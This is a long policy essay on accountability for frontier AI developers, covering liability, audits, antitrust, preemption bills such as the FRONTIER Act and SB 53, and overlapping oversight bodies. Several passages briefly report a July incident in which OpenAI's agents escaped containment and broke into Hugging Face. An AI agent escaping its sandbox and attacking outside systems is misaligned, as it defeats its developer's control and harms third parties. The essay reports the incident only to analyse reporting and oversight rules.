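A forum can judge people on whether they worked sensibly (process accountability) or on whether they got a good result (outcome accountability). Defenders of process accountability consider it unfair to punish people for bad luck. Defenders of outcome accountability reply that people who only have to follow procedures will use them as an excuse.

*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews the experiments, most of which favour process accountability. People who expected to explain how they reached a decision were less likely to keep investing in a failing project. They also searched for information more thoroughly and made better-calibrated probability estimates, so events they called 70% likely, for example, happened closer to 70% of the time.

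Outcome accountability did better in some cases. In one experiment, it worsened performance on simple analytical tasks but improved it on tasks that required an overall impression of many features. In another, people who had to be accurate were less likely to use a formula the experimenters gave them, and looked for something better. Process accountability can also make people more vulnerable to the decoy effect, in which an irrelevant extra option changes their choice between the original ones.

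Patil and colleagues doubt that these results apply directly to real organisations. Participants in the process experiments usually didn't know which methods their judges preferred, so they had to think hard about what anyone might criticise. Employees often know exactly which procedure their managers expect, and may follow it even if it is bad. The experimenters also typically promised an interview to people who would have to explain their methods, but offered some of those judged on results only a bonus for being right. The interview may have made people feel respected, which could explain part of the benefit.

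Frontier AI companies are held accountable for both process and outcomes. The yearly audit in Illinois mostly covers process, because the auditor checks whether a company complied with the law and its own framework. A lawsuit for damages starts with a harmful outcome, although a negligence claim also examines the company's methods. Outcomes are a poor guide to catastrophic risk, since a reckless developer may be lucky for years. But a company that knows what its auditor will check may concentrate on producing the right documents. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that documentation does not directly reduce risk, and that nobody has settled how to design it so that it reliably leads to safer decisions.

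Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, argues that more AI regulation can leave an organisation with less control over its systems. In his account, responsibility spreads across legal, ethics, audit and technical departments, and companies set up committees that look impressive but can't stop anything. Frimpong offers no data, and many of his examples are banks and hospitals that depend on other companies' models. Frontier developers control their own models, so that part of the argument hardly applies to them. Scattered responsibility is a problem at OpenAI, where the warnings in May stayed with one team. But OpenAI responded by writing clearer rules about who must pass on a concern, which suggests that it previously had too few rules rather than too many.

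### Safety records and lawsuits

A company that investigates its own mistakes learns how to avoid them, but it also produces documents that a claimant can use in court. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, reports that cyber insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers and hide investigation findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The study predicts that AI companies will do the same.

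American law usually protects confidential communications with a lawyer, so a company that puts its lawyers in charge of an investigation can often keep at least part of the findings from claimants. This could also keep the findings from outside experts. Anthropic's agreement with METR, for example, excludes legally privileged material. That exclusion is normal for a company that faces lawsuits, and it doesn't show that Anthropic has hidden a safety investigation in this way.

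The incentive is strong at AI companies because internal warnings have already helped the claimant in *Garcia*. The record of decisions that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would give claimants better evidence, including the names of people who objected.

However, fear of lawsuits doesn't always stop a company from disclosing damaging facts. In August OpenAI admitted in a detailed report that one team had noticed warning signs weeks before the break-in, and California sued in November. OpenAI may have expected the facts to come out anyway. Keeping fewer records is also risky, because a court can penalise a company that destroys evidence when it expects a lawsuit, and a jury may regard a failure to investigate as careless.

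### Disclosure and security

The public needs evidence to judge a developer's safety claims, but some of that evidence could help attackers or competitors. In the clearest documented case, Anthropic heavily redacted METR's study of the company's research speed.

Sam McCandlish defends the redactions by citing both commercial sensitivity and the danger of helping others go faster. These reasons deserve different treatment, because the public has an interest in secrecy when a passage would help someone build a dangerous system, but secrecy mainly benefits Anthropic when the passage would only help a competitor win customers. A method for speeding up research could do both, and a reader who can't see the passage can't tell which reason matters more.

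Security researchers have a partial solution for software flaws. They usually tell the maker first and publish the details once users have had time to install a fix. This works less well for knowledge about training models, which can remain useful to a competitor or hostile government long after publication. The alternative is to show the evidence to a few trusted people, as Anthropic did with METR.

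### Deadlines and caution

The written policies of OpenAI and Anthropic reflect commercial pressure. Under both, how cautious the company must be depends on what its competitors do as well as what its specialists think of the model. Investors add to this pressure by pushing for growth.

Political pressure also shortened the time for expert review in June, when President Trump's order allowed the government 30 days of early access to new models instead of the 90 days in the drafts. The change shows that speed mattered to the White House, but testers may not have needed 90 days, so it may not have made the tests worse.

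Deadlines meant to make a company safer can conflict with good work. Anthropic gave this reason when it doubled the interval between its evaluations to six months. Romzek (2014) complained that people often demand knee-jerk reactions when calls for accountability are heated. A company rushing to meet the White House Accord's December deadline may hire whichever auditor is available.

On the other hand, Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI had not pushed back when his safety committee asked for delays. The company's two-week pause in August also shows that a developer can choose caution despite fierce commercial competition, at least after a serious public failure.

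### Competition law and agreements to slow down

American competition law prohibits companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors can often lawfully share safety research or develop common test methods, but an agreement to delay new models carries much more legal risk because it resembles an agreement to limit supply.

Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would do inferior work and endanger the public. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already chosen competition. Government encouragement may not protect companies either, since the Court held in a 1940 case about petrol prices that officials' tacit approval gave the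 oil companies no immunity.

Antitrust rules matter for the White House Accord, under which the companies agreed to meet regularly and set common standards. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over an alleged slowdown. The suits may fail, but they give the companies' lawyers a reason to be careful about what engineers discuss with competitors.

The conflict is sharpest for a company that, like Anthropic, doubts that pausing would help if its competitors didn't pause too. Such a company would consider a joint pause the most useful kind, but a joint pause is also the kind most likely to break the law.

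Developers still have lawful options. Each can pause on its own, as OpenAI did. They can jointly lobby Congress for a law that slows all developers down, because American courts generally protect lobbying from antitrust claims. They can also ask the Justice Department how it would view a proposed agreement, although a favourable answer wouldn't stop a private plaintiff from suing.

### Real conflicts or convenient excuses?

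Companies have an interest in describing scrutiny as harmful. *Does Public Accountability Work?* (Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart, 2008) considers whether officials complain about accountability because it works, but doesn't dismiss their complaints, since scholars with nothing to gain have made similar ones. It suggests four signs that an organisation has too much accountability: extraordinary demands on its time, standards that contradict one another, standards that go far beyond good practice, and standards that encourage people to pursue the wrong goals or evade the rules.

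Frontier developers show some of these signs. Demands for openness can conflict with demands for security, and penalizing developers for breaking their own frameworks encourages them to make vague promises. But the American state laws largely let companies write their own safety standards, so those standards can hardly go far beyond what the companies consider good practice. There have also been no penalties so far, so it would be hard to argue that developers are generally too accountable, even if particular demands conflict.

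Better evidence could separate a real conflict from an excuse:

| Conflict | Would suggest a real conflict | Would suggest an excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Safety records and lawsuits | Staff record less after a lawsuit, and more once the law protects honest reports | The company withholds findings even from people who couldn't use them in court |
| Disclosure and security | An independent expert who has read the redacted passages agrees that they are dangerous | The passages are mainly embarrassing, or the company also refuses confidential access |
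| Deadlines and caution | Dated objections show that managers overruled specialists in order to keep up with a competitor | The company moves just as fast when it has a clear lead |
| Competition law and cooperation | Lawyers block a specific safety agreement, and the company then asks for official guidance or a common legal rule | The company opposes a law that would bind all its competitors equally |

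The companies hold much of this evidence, and lawyers may be able to keep some of it private. METR has the right to object publicly to Anthropic's redactions, which provides a partial test of this. If METR objected, readers would know that an expert who had seen the passage disagreed with the company's reasons for hiding it.

A company's own choices are easier to observe. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith and responsibly disclose what they find. It adds that developers can act before legislation passes by publishing explicit permission for such tests and promising not to retaliate against researchers who find flaws. A developer that has not taken these steps has a weak excuse if it blames the law for a lack of outside testing.

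## Exchanging one form of accountability for another: liability shields and preemption

Legislators sometimes offer developers protection from lawsuits if they accept outside certification, or exemption from state rules if they accept a federal one. If the two checks do the same job, removing one saves money and the public loses nothing. But if each catches problems the other misses, the public loses some protection, even though the company is still accountable to someone.

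### Are rules and lawsuits substitutes?

Governments often use both safety rules and liability. A drug maker, for example, must test a medicine before selling it and can still be sued afterwards. Economists, however, long treated the two as substitutes and recommended whichever was cheaper to run. The threat of a lawsuit is a cheap way to make people careful when they cut down a tree, while rules on air pollution cost less than separate lawsuits by every neighbour.

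Shavell justified using both liability and regulation by pointing to companies that can't pay for all the harm they cause or might escape a lawsuit. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found another reason to use both, which is that a company doesn't know in advance how much care a court will demand. This applies even to a rich company that always ends up in court.

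The working-paper version by Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) models a company that chooses a level of care x, which costs C(x) and leaves an expected harm of A(x). The best level for society, x*, minimises C(x) + A(x). Under negligence law, however, the company pays for the harm only if a court finds it took too little care. If R(x) is the probability of that finding, the company minimises C(x) + R(x)A(x).

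Extra care saves the company money in two ways. It reduces the harm, although the company counts only part of this saving because it may not have to pay. It also lowers the chance of losing in court, which benefits the company but not society. The company will take less care than x* if C′(x*)[1 − R(x*)] is larger than A(x*)q(x*), where q(x*) is how fast the chance of losing falls as care increases. If A(x*)q(x*) is larger, the company will take more care than x*.

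In the earlier example, a $40 million precaution halves an expected harm of $100 million. Here the company can also buy a little less, a little more or far more protection. With narrow doubt, it sees a 45% chance that a court will demand $35 million of care, a 45% chance of $45 million and a 10% chance of $40 million. With wide doubt, the two 45% possibilities are $0 and $80 million instead. All figures in the table are in millions of dollars.

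| Spending on care | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Company's expected cost, narrow doubt | Company's expected cost, wide doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | **55** |
| 35 | 56 | 91 | 65.8 | 65.8 |
| 40 | 50 | **90** | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 45 | 47 | 92 | **45** | 66.2 |
| 80 | 40 | 120 | 80 | 80 |

When the company is slightly unsure how much spending the court will demand, it spends $45 million, because the last $5 million makes it certain to win. When it is very unsure, it spends nothing, because it has a good chance of winning anyway and could lose even after spending $40 million. In both cases the court demands $40 million on average, which is also the best amount for society.

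If a rule now requires at least $35 million of care, and the court never demands less than that, the company with wide doubts will spend $40 million, because the extra $5 million saves it more than $8 million in expected damages.

In the general model, a minimum rule always increases care, so it helps only if the company would otherwise take too little. Kolstad and colleagues conclude that regulators should normally set the minimum below the ideal level, because the threat of a lawsuit makes companies take some additional care. The rule should demand the ideal level only where there is no liability. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, completed the argument by adding a mild assumption.

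The model also assumes that a company can follow the rule and still lose in court. If compliance were a complete defence, companies would have no legal reason to do more than the rule requires.

Frontier AI resembles the case of wide doubt, because no court has settled how much testing a reasonable developer does. The 1987 paper gives genetic engineering, then equally new, as an example of this problem. Rules and lawsuits are therefore complements for now. The argument for using both may weaken once enough rulings have made it predictable what courts require. It would remain stronger for fatal harms, because money can't fully compensate the victim, and *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* finds that a combination can be the best policy for such harms.

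### Certification in return for a shield

A safe harbour protects a company from some liability if it meets a stated standard. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes one for AI developers. A government commission would license several private bodies, which would publish safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to join and which body to use. Nobody could sue a certified developer in tort over a customer's misuse of its models.

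The shield would not block claims under consumer protection or civil rights laws. It also would not cover a developer's own use of a model, so Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI. It would probably block the Florida State University suits, which concern a gunman's use of ChatGPT. It is less clear whether it would block suits over suicides, because the families blame the product's design for harm to its user.

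Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone network, on which many other activities depend, and notes that fraud victims can't sue the phone company over a swindler's calls. He also objects that judges and jurors without expertise would write the first safety standards, and that claimants tend to sue the richest company instead of the one most at fault. By his figures, victims receive about half of the money awarded in tort cases, compared with 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries.

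The telephone comparison has two weaknesses. A phone company only carries the swindler's words, whereas a chatbot writes its own. Ball also acknowledges that many of the industries with such protection are among the most heavily regulated in the country, while American frontier developers largely write their own safety standards.

The effect of a shield depends on the certifier. Suppose customer misuse would cause all the harm in the $40 million example, and the developer would be strictly liable for it without the shield.

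| Developer | No shield | Shield; certifier requires the precaution | Shield; certifier doesn't require it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could pay all $100 billion of harm | Buys it | Buys it | Skips it |
| Could pay at most $50 billion | Skips it | Buys it | Skips it |

Without a shield, the richer company buys the precaution because doing so saves $50 million in expected damages. The shield removes that saving, so the company will buy the precaution only if the certifier requires it. Liability alone wouldn't have persuaded the poorer company to buy it, so a strict certifier would be an improvement in that case. Ball would deny protection to reckless or grossly negligent developers, but a developer that skips one worthwhile precaution might be neither.

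The shield gives the certifier some bargaining power. Without the shield, the richer company expects to pay $90 million: $40 million for the precaution and $50 million in remaining damages. It would therefore accept any certificate that cost less than $90 million. But the victims would bear the remaining $50 million of expected harm, unless the law also created a compensation fund. Kolstad and colleagues' result raises another concern, because a certifier can't rely on lawsuits to add care beyond its standard.

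Developers would also have a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would remove the liability protection from all its clients. A developer would then risk losing its own protection if it shared a certifier with careless competitors. He admits that this is a blunt instrument, and a commission might hesitate to use it against a body that had certified most of the industry.

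Ball suggests milder versions that would reduce these problems. For example, the shield could stop at $500 million of property damage, so a company facing a possible $100 billion disaster would still have a strong reason to buy the precaution. Another version would have a certificate create only a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which a claimant could try to disprove.

Legislators have proposed similar trades. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims. The federal RISE Act, introduced the same year, would have protected developers who published technical information about their products from some lawsuits over professionals' use of those products.

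The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would shield licensed verification organisations instead. Nobody could sue such an organisation over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The claimant would need clear and convincing evidence, and an organisation that had followed the rules could not be guilty of willful misconduct.

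Some protection from liability may be necessary, since few specialist firms could pay for a catastrophe or buy enough insurance against one. But a merely careless verifier would mainly risk losing its licence. *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, lists no similar shield for developers.

### Preemption without a replacement

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump sought a similar result without a statute by signing Executive Order 14365. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband grant programme.

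Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes a dispute over Colorado's AI Act, a 2024 law on AI used in important decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over the law, and Colorado replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version, which relies on notices, drops important safety and testing requirements. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where they conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no such power.

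Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed a frontier AI law that would have required public safety plans and incident reports within 15 days, and given whistleblowers a right to sue. In February, the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Other legislators may also have had doubts, so the letter may not have been decisive.

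These moves impose no new federal duties on developers. The White House published a legislative framework in March 2026, but the law firm Latham & Watkins points out that it does not bind Congress.

### What the bills in Congress offer in return

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Federal duties in their place | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Broad freeze for three years | Transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, outside verification | Sponsors reworked its frontier AI provisions into the FRONTIER Act |
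| FRONTIER Act, July text | Duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Safety frameworks, yearly audits, outside verification, emergency orders | In committee |
| Trahan's November revision | Only those less protective than the federal law | The July duties, more incident reporting, and disclosure and audits for AI that helps build its successors | Summary published, but no full text |

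The July bill would require more of developers than the state laws do. Unlike those laws, it would have a federal official set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and require the largest developers to get an outside judgement on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It would also cover well-funded laboratories whose revenue could be too low for most of SB 53 to apply. Developers would have to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, so the escape of OpenAI's agents could have been reportable before they reached Hugging Face.

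Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it the best AI safety bill in any jurisdiction, though he wanted some changes, according to a press release on Capitol Releases.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would end state duties immediately, while the market for outside verification would take years to develop. If the bill became law on July 1, 2027, California could no longer enforce SB 53's framework duty from that day, but developers wouldn't need a federal framework until July 1, 2028. ARI also notes that the preemption never expires and that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

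The bill doesn't make entirely clear which state laws it would preempt. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. A state could argue that "new" exempts its existing laws, but Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. States could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI relies on such laws, so it could probably proceed, as could ordinary negligence claims.

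State attorneys general could also choose to receive federal reports and enforce the federal rules. The sponsors said of their June draft that having several enforcers would prevent the federal government from becoming a single point of failure (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). But under the verification rules, a federal lawsuit would pause a state's lawsuit over the same violation, so a federal attorney general friendly to a developer could file a weak case to delay the states' lawsuits.

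### One rulebook or fifty?

A strong argument for a national standard is that a model trained in California can cause a disaster in Ohio, where voters have no say over California's rules. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. The federal government can also draw on classified information about threats, and one agency could hire enough specialists more easily than fifty could.

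Companies also want consistent rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said that states could define AI products differently and that some services might leave states where compliance became too hard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He was particularly worried about smaller businesses.

That worry applies more to AI law in general than to frontier safety laws, whose main duties fall on a few very large companies. CCIA's chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

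The best argument for state laws is that they are already in place. California passed its law while Congress was still debating, New York shortened the reporting deadline, and Illinois added audits. The FRONTIER Act adopts yearly audits from the start, and its definition of an incident avoids a gap that the July break-in exposed in the state laws. States can also correct mistakes while Congress is deadlocked. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act, and Fiefia said three years is "a lifetime in AI".

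States can learn only so much this way. The three frontier laws share most of their wording, so comparing them tests few different ideas. And if a state set its safety standard too low, people everywhere could suffer. States are therefore better placed to try out different deadlines, audits and reporting systems than to try out different levels of catastrophic risk.

Trahan's revision would set a national minimum and allow stricter state laws, but Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not yet agreed to it. Somebody would have to decide which law is more protective. New York's 72-hour deadline is tight, for instance, but it applies to fewer kinds of incident than the July bill covers. Comparing the laws duty by duty would let a state keep its deadline without keeping its narrower definition of an incident. Industry might reasonably complain that it would still face several sets of rules.

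### Counting one report for another

States can also reduce duplication themselves through deemed compliance, which treats a company that follows one set of rules as if it had followed another. SB 53 contains such a clause for reporting critical safety incidents. California's emergency office, Cal OES, can recognise a federal reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule instead.

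California keeps much more control under this clause than under preemption. Breaking the federal rule would also violate SB 53, so the state's attorney general could still seek a penalty. Cal OES must also withdraw its recognition if the federal rule no longer qualifies. But the federal rule doesn't have to require a report to California, so the state could lose the information even though the developer's duty stayed the same.

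The clause doesn't cover safety frameworks or transparency reports, and it applies only to federal rules. A developer that reported an incident to New York within 72 hours would still have to report it to California. If states recognised one another's rules, accepting New York's deadline would delay reports to California very little, while accepting California's would delay reports to New York by up to 12 days.

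### What California and New York gave up

The state laws are themselves compromises. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53. New York's legislature first passed a stronger RAISE Act and later amended it to resemble California's law.

| Earlier provision | What replaced it |
|---|---|
| SB 1047: a duty of care that courts could enforce after a disaster | SB 53: a duty to publish a safety framework and follow it |
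| SB 53 draft: yearly outside audits from 2030 | A description of any outside evaluators' role |
| SB 53 draft: whistleblower protection for contractors and all employees | Narrower protection, mainly for safety staff |
| RAISE Act: a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | A duty to publish a safety framework and follow it |
| RAISE Act: penalties of up to $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

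Whether these were good trades depends on the alternative. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so California's realistic choice in 2025 may have been between SB 53 and no law. The public kept more than the table shows, because neither state gave developers a liability shield. A family can still sue for negligence, although it can't rely on the duties that legislators dropped.

The audit requirement reappeared in Illinois less than a year after California enacted SB 53 without it. A state can adopt a requirement that another state gave up in negotiations only if federal law permits it.

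### When an exchange leaves the public no worse off

Exchanging one form of accountability for another preserves the public's protection only if the new duty covers the same conduct, produces at least as much care, and starts before the old one ends. Someone independent of the developer must be able to enforce the new duty. Victims who lose the right to sue need another source of compensation, and legislators need a way to reverse the exchange if it fails.

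| Condition | Ball's safe harbour | FRONTIER Act, July text | SB 53's clause on incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conduct | If certifiers cover customer misuse | Yes, and more incidents | Yes |
| At least as much care | Depends on the certifier | Probably, once it is running | Federal rule must be equivalent or stricter |
| No gap | Met; the shield comes with the certificate | Not met; up to a year without a required framework | Met |
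| Independent enforcement | Certifier chosen by the developer, overseen by a commission | Federal and state attorneys general | California's attorney general |
| Compensation | Lost for customer misuse | Unchanged under general law | Unchanged |
| Way back | Government can revoke licences | No expiry date | State can withdraw recognition |

The December 2025 executive order fails as an exchange because it offers no new duty. Ball's proposal could be an adequate exchange if it included strict certifiers and a compensation fund. The FRONTIER Act needs a smaller change, since Congress could let each state duty lapse only when the matching federal duty takes effect.

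## Making overlapping checks work together

When several accountability forums cover the same conduct, one can catch what another misses. Designers of nuclear plants deliberately pay for this kind of redundancy, because a backup can work when the main safety system fails. Legislators who exchange one check for another, however, usually regard two checks on the same conduct as wasteful.

### Backups and mutual dependence

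Scott (2000), *Accountability in the Regulatory State*, uses Britain's privately run prisons as an example of overlapping checks. An official called a controller works inside each prison, checks every day that the operator is keeping to its contract, and can impose penalties. Daily contact with the prison's director may lead the controller to share the director's view of what is reasonable, a problem known as capture. But inspectors, an ombudsman, auditors and the courts also oversee the prison, so one of them would probably notice if this happened.

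Scott calls a second arrangement "interdependence". After Britain privatised the phone company BT, BT had to justify itself to a regulator, Oftel. Oftel had to justify its decisions to BT, rival phone companies, ministers and the courts. Each had information, authority or expertise that others needed, so each had to keep explaining itself.

OpenAI and the evaluator METR depend on each other in a similar way. METR needs access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI needs an evaluator that outsiders trust. OpenAI has the stronger position because it could hire a different evaluator, while METR can't study OpenAI's unreleased models anywhere else. Scott warns that a powerful firm can come to dominate such a network.

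*The Private Role in Public Governance* (Freeman, 2000) extends the argument to private bodies with public functions, such as nursing homes, prison companies and organisations that set technical standards. It proposes judging their "aggregate" accountability, which means no single check has to be enough alone if the checks are enough together. These checks include a company's own procedures, its contracts, market pressure, professional norms, outside monitors and the threat of regulation. Frontier developers have a public function of this kind because American state laws let them write safety standards that a court can enforce.

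Private groups can also help enforce the law. Many US environmental laws let citizens sue polluters, which helps agencies that lack the staff to pursue every violation, although critics say these suits disrupt the agencies' priorities. The state frontier AI laws do not allow such suits, so the Midas Project could not sue OpenAI when it accused the company of breaking SB 53.

Freeman accepts that some contracts between governments and companies are "sweetheart deals" and that each arrangement needs its own analysis. Checks also don't reinforce each other if they cover different conduct. For example, a jury that examines a chatbot's advice to a suicidal user learns nothing about whether the developer can contain its agents during a test.

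### How much three checks miss

Suppose three forums each miss 20% of a developer's safety problems. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss the same problem in only 0.8% of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose all three rely on one report by the company, and the report omits 10% of the problems. The forums can't catch any of those, and they all miss 0.8% of the other 90%, for a total of about 10.7%.

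| Arrangement | Problems nobody catches |
|---|---|
| One forum with full information | 20% |
| Three independent forums | 0.8% |
| Three forums that rely on the company's report | 10.7% |
| Four forums that rely on the company's report | 10.1% |
| Three forums, one of which has its own evidence | 2.7% |

Adding a fourth forum that reads the same report hardly helps, but giving one of the original three its own evidence, such as the company's raw logs, cuts the number of missed problems by about three-quarters. That figure is somewhat optimistic, because problems the company leaves out of the report are probably harder to find than most.

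Scott warns that checks can fail together in this way when an organisation hides information from several forums. The information can also be missing for innocent reasons. In May and June 2026, the early warnings about OpenAI's agents stayed within one team, so having another regulator waiting for the company's report would have made no difference.

Forums can fail together even when they have good information. For example, none of the three state laws covers an event outside their shared definition of a critical safety incident. Similarly, evaluators who run the same tests may miss the same problems.

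People may also take less care when they know that others are checking. If each of the three independent forums carelessly missed 60% of problems, 21.6% would get past all three, slightly more than one careful forum would miss alone.

Overlapping checks also hold up more safe models when every forum can block a release. If three forums each wrongly object to 5% of safe models, and their errors are independent, together they will hold up about 14%. It therefore makes sense to let many people examine a model but give only a few of them the power to stop it.

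### When redundancy becomes overload

In *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability*, Schillemans and Bovens (2011) examined whether answering to too many forums does harm. They studied five large Dutch public agencies, each of which answered to both a ministry and a supervisory board, and drew on about 90 interviews. Earlier scholars had predicted seven problems, including high costs, conflicting expectations, blame games and paralysis.

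The actual problems were moderate. Senior officials had little time for the boards, and one complained that staff saw some documents three times. Ministries and boards sometimes blamed each other when things went wrong. But ministry officials also valued the boards as early warning systems, and the boards gave them information they might not otherwise have had.

Schillemans and Bovens attribute this partly to a clear ranking of the forums. When a ministry and a board disagreed, the ministry won every time. The boards also usually took the agency's side and rarely used their formal powers, so the study can't show that five demanding forums would conflict as little.

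In a later experiment, *Dissecting multiple accountabilities*, Aleksovska and Schillemans (2022) gave 270 Dutch regulators a realistic scenario and tested whether they would seek help or procrastinate. Both the number of forums and conflicts between their demands affected the regulators' responses, but the conflicts mattered more. This suggests that getting forums to agree on common questions could relieve more pressure on AI developers than abolishing a forum.

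A company may even welcome more forums. The political scientist Robert Keohane, whom Schillemans and Bovens quote, observed that an organisation can cleverly weaken accountability by multiplying the people it answers to. For example, a developer could use a lenient evaluator's approval to deflect a stricter regulator. Somebody therefore has to decide which forum acts first and which one prevails.

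### Who is told, who acts and who can stop a release

One way to organise the checks is to regulate the company as a whole. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests covering any developer that spends more than, for example, $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the computing power used in training is a poor guide to danger. In 2024 OpenAI's small o1-mini model was better at mathematics and coding than many frontier models, although it almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10^26 operations.

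Some dangers also don't come from a single model. A foreign government could steal a secret algorithm, an employee could sabotage a safety system, or two fairly harmless models could be dangerous together. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a developer could have to report regularly on dangerous new capabilities, and again whenever it made a particularly risky decision, so nobody would have to argue about whether an adjusted model counted as a new one.

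The July break-in supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's case, because a test based on the company's spending would avoid the doubt about whether SB 53 covered the main model involved. A company might try to avoid the rules by dividing itself into smaller firms, but courts and regulators have long experience of treating such firms as a single company. A harder problem is that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers too small for the rules to cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and argue that the largest companies would still need special attention. They leave open whether an outsider should be able to stop a release.

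A register of models would answer that question. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes requiring developers to register their most advanced models with the government before deploying them. Developers would disclose, in confidence, each model's size, training data, test results and known risks, but wouldn't have to meet any safety standard. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new employee is allowed to work. If the government found a serious danger, it could suspend the registration, and customers would have to stop using the model.

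The register could also reveal dangers that no single company would see. If one developer reported a dangerous capability, officials would know which similar models to investigate. But the duty would apply only to models that a developer wanted to deploy. The main model in the attack on Hugging Face would have stayed off the register, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have also proposed regulatory markets. The government would set the required outcome, for example that a model must not let a terrorist group build a biological weapon more easily than it could with other tools. Competing private regulators would turn that goal into tests and technical requirements, and each developer would choose its regulator. The government would license the private regulators and check that their methods worked. In Ball's safe harbour, by contrast,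 private bodies would publish the safety standards themselves.

Such a market could attract specialists whom governments can't afford. It would work best where officials can count failures, as they can with accidents involving self-driving cars. If a private regulator were too lenient about biological weapons, years might pass without an attack, and the government would have little evidence that anything was wrong. Clark's company would be among those regulated, which is a reason to examine the details carefully.

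Rosenbacke and colleagues want an independent supervisor inside each company. Developers would pay into a common fund, so no company would pay its own supervisor directly. The supervisor would take a concern to a named senior manager, then to the board, and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. A person outside the chief executive's control could halt a training run above a set size, the release of a model above a set level of capability, or the use of autonomous agents outside a sealed environment.

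Developers could create this system by contract, without waiting for a law. But a company could then withdraw when a stop became expensive. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that it would eventually take a statute to bind unwilling companies. Three of the four also disclose that they work on tools for reviewing such decisions.

| Design | Who gets the information | Who acts first | Who can stop a release |
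|---|---|---|---|
| Company-level regulation | Government, the public or both | Depends on the law | Left open |
| Registration of models | A government registry, in confidence | The registry | The registry, by suspending a model |
| Regulatory market | A licensed private regulator | The private regulator | Depends on the powers in its licence |
| Supervisor inside the company | The supervisor; the independent body if the dispute continues | The supervisor | The person with the power to halt |
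| Common incident report | Several authorities at once | One authority leads on the facts | Each authority, under its existing powers |

These designs can work together. A company-level law could define which developers are covered, and a supervisor could watch their training and testing. A register could then control what reaches customers. Everyone would learn from incident reports when one of these checks had failed.

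### What banks can teach AI developers

Bank supervision is the most complete precedent because supervisors work inside large banks but hold authority from outside them. The state or a levy funds their work. They can begin with a question or a warning, then order a bank to freeze a product, withhold a dividend or raise more capital. In the most serious cases, they can withdraw its licence.

The system also began voluntarily. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks supervised one another through the clearing house they used to settle payments. The clearing house examined members when rumours spread, published what it found, and suspended or expelled those that failed. Rosenbacke and colleagues use this example to argue that AI developers could start with a contract and leave the law until later.

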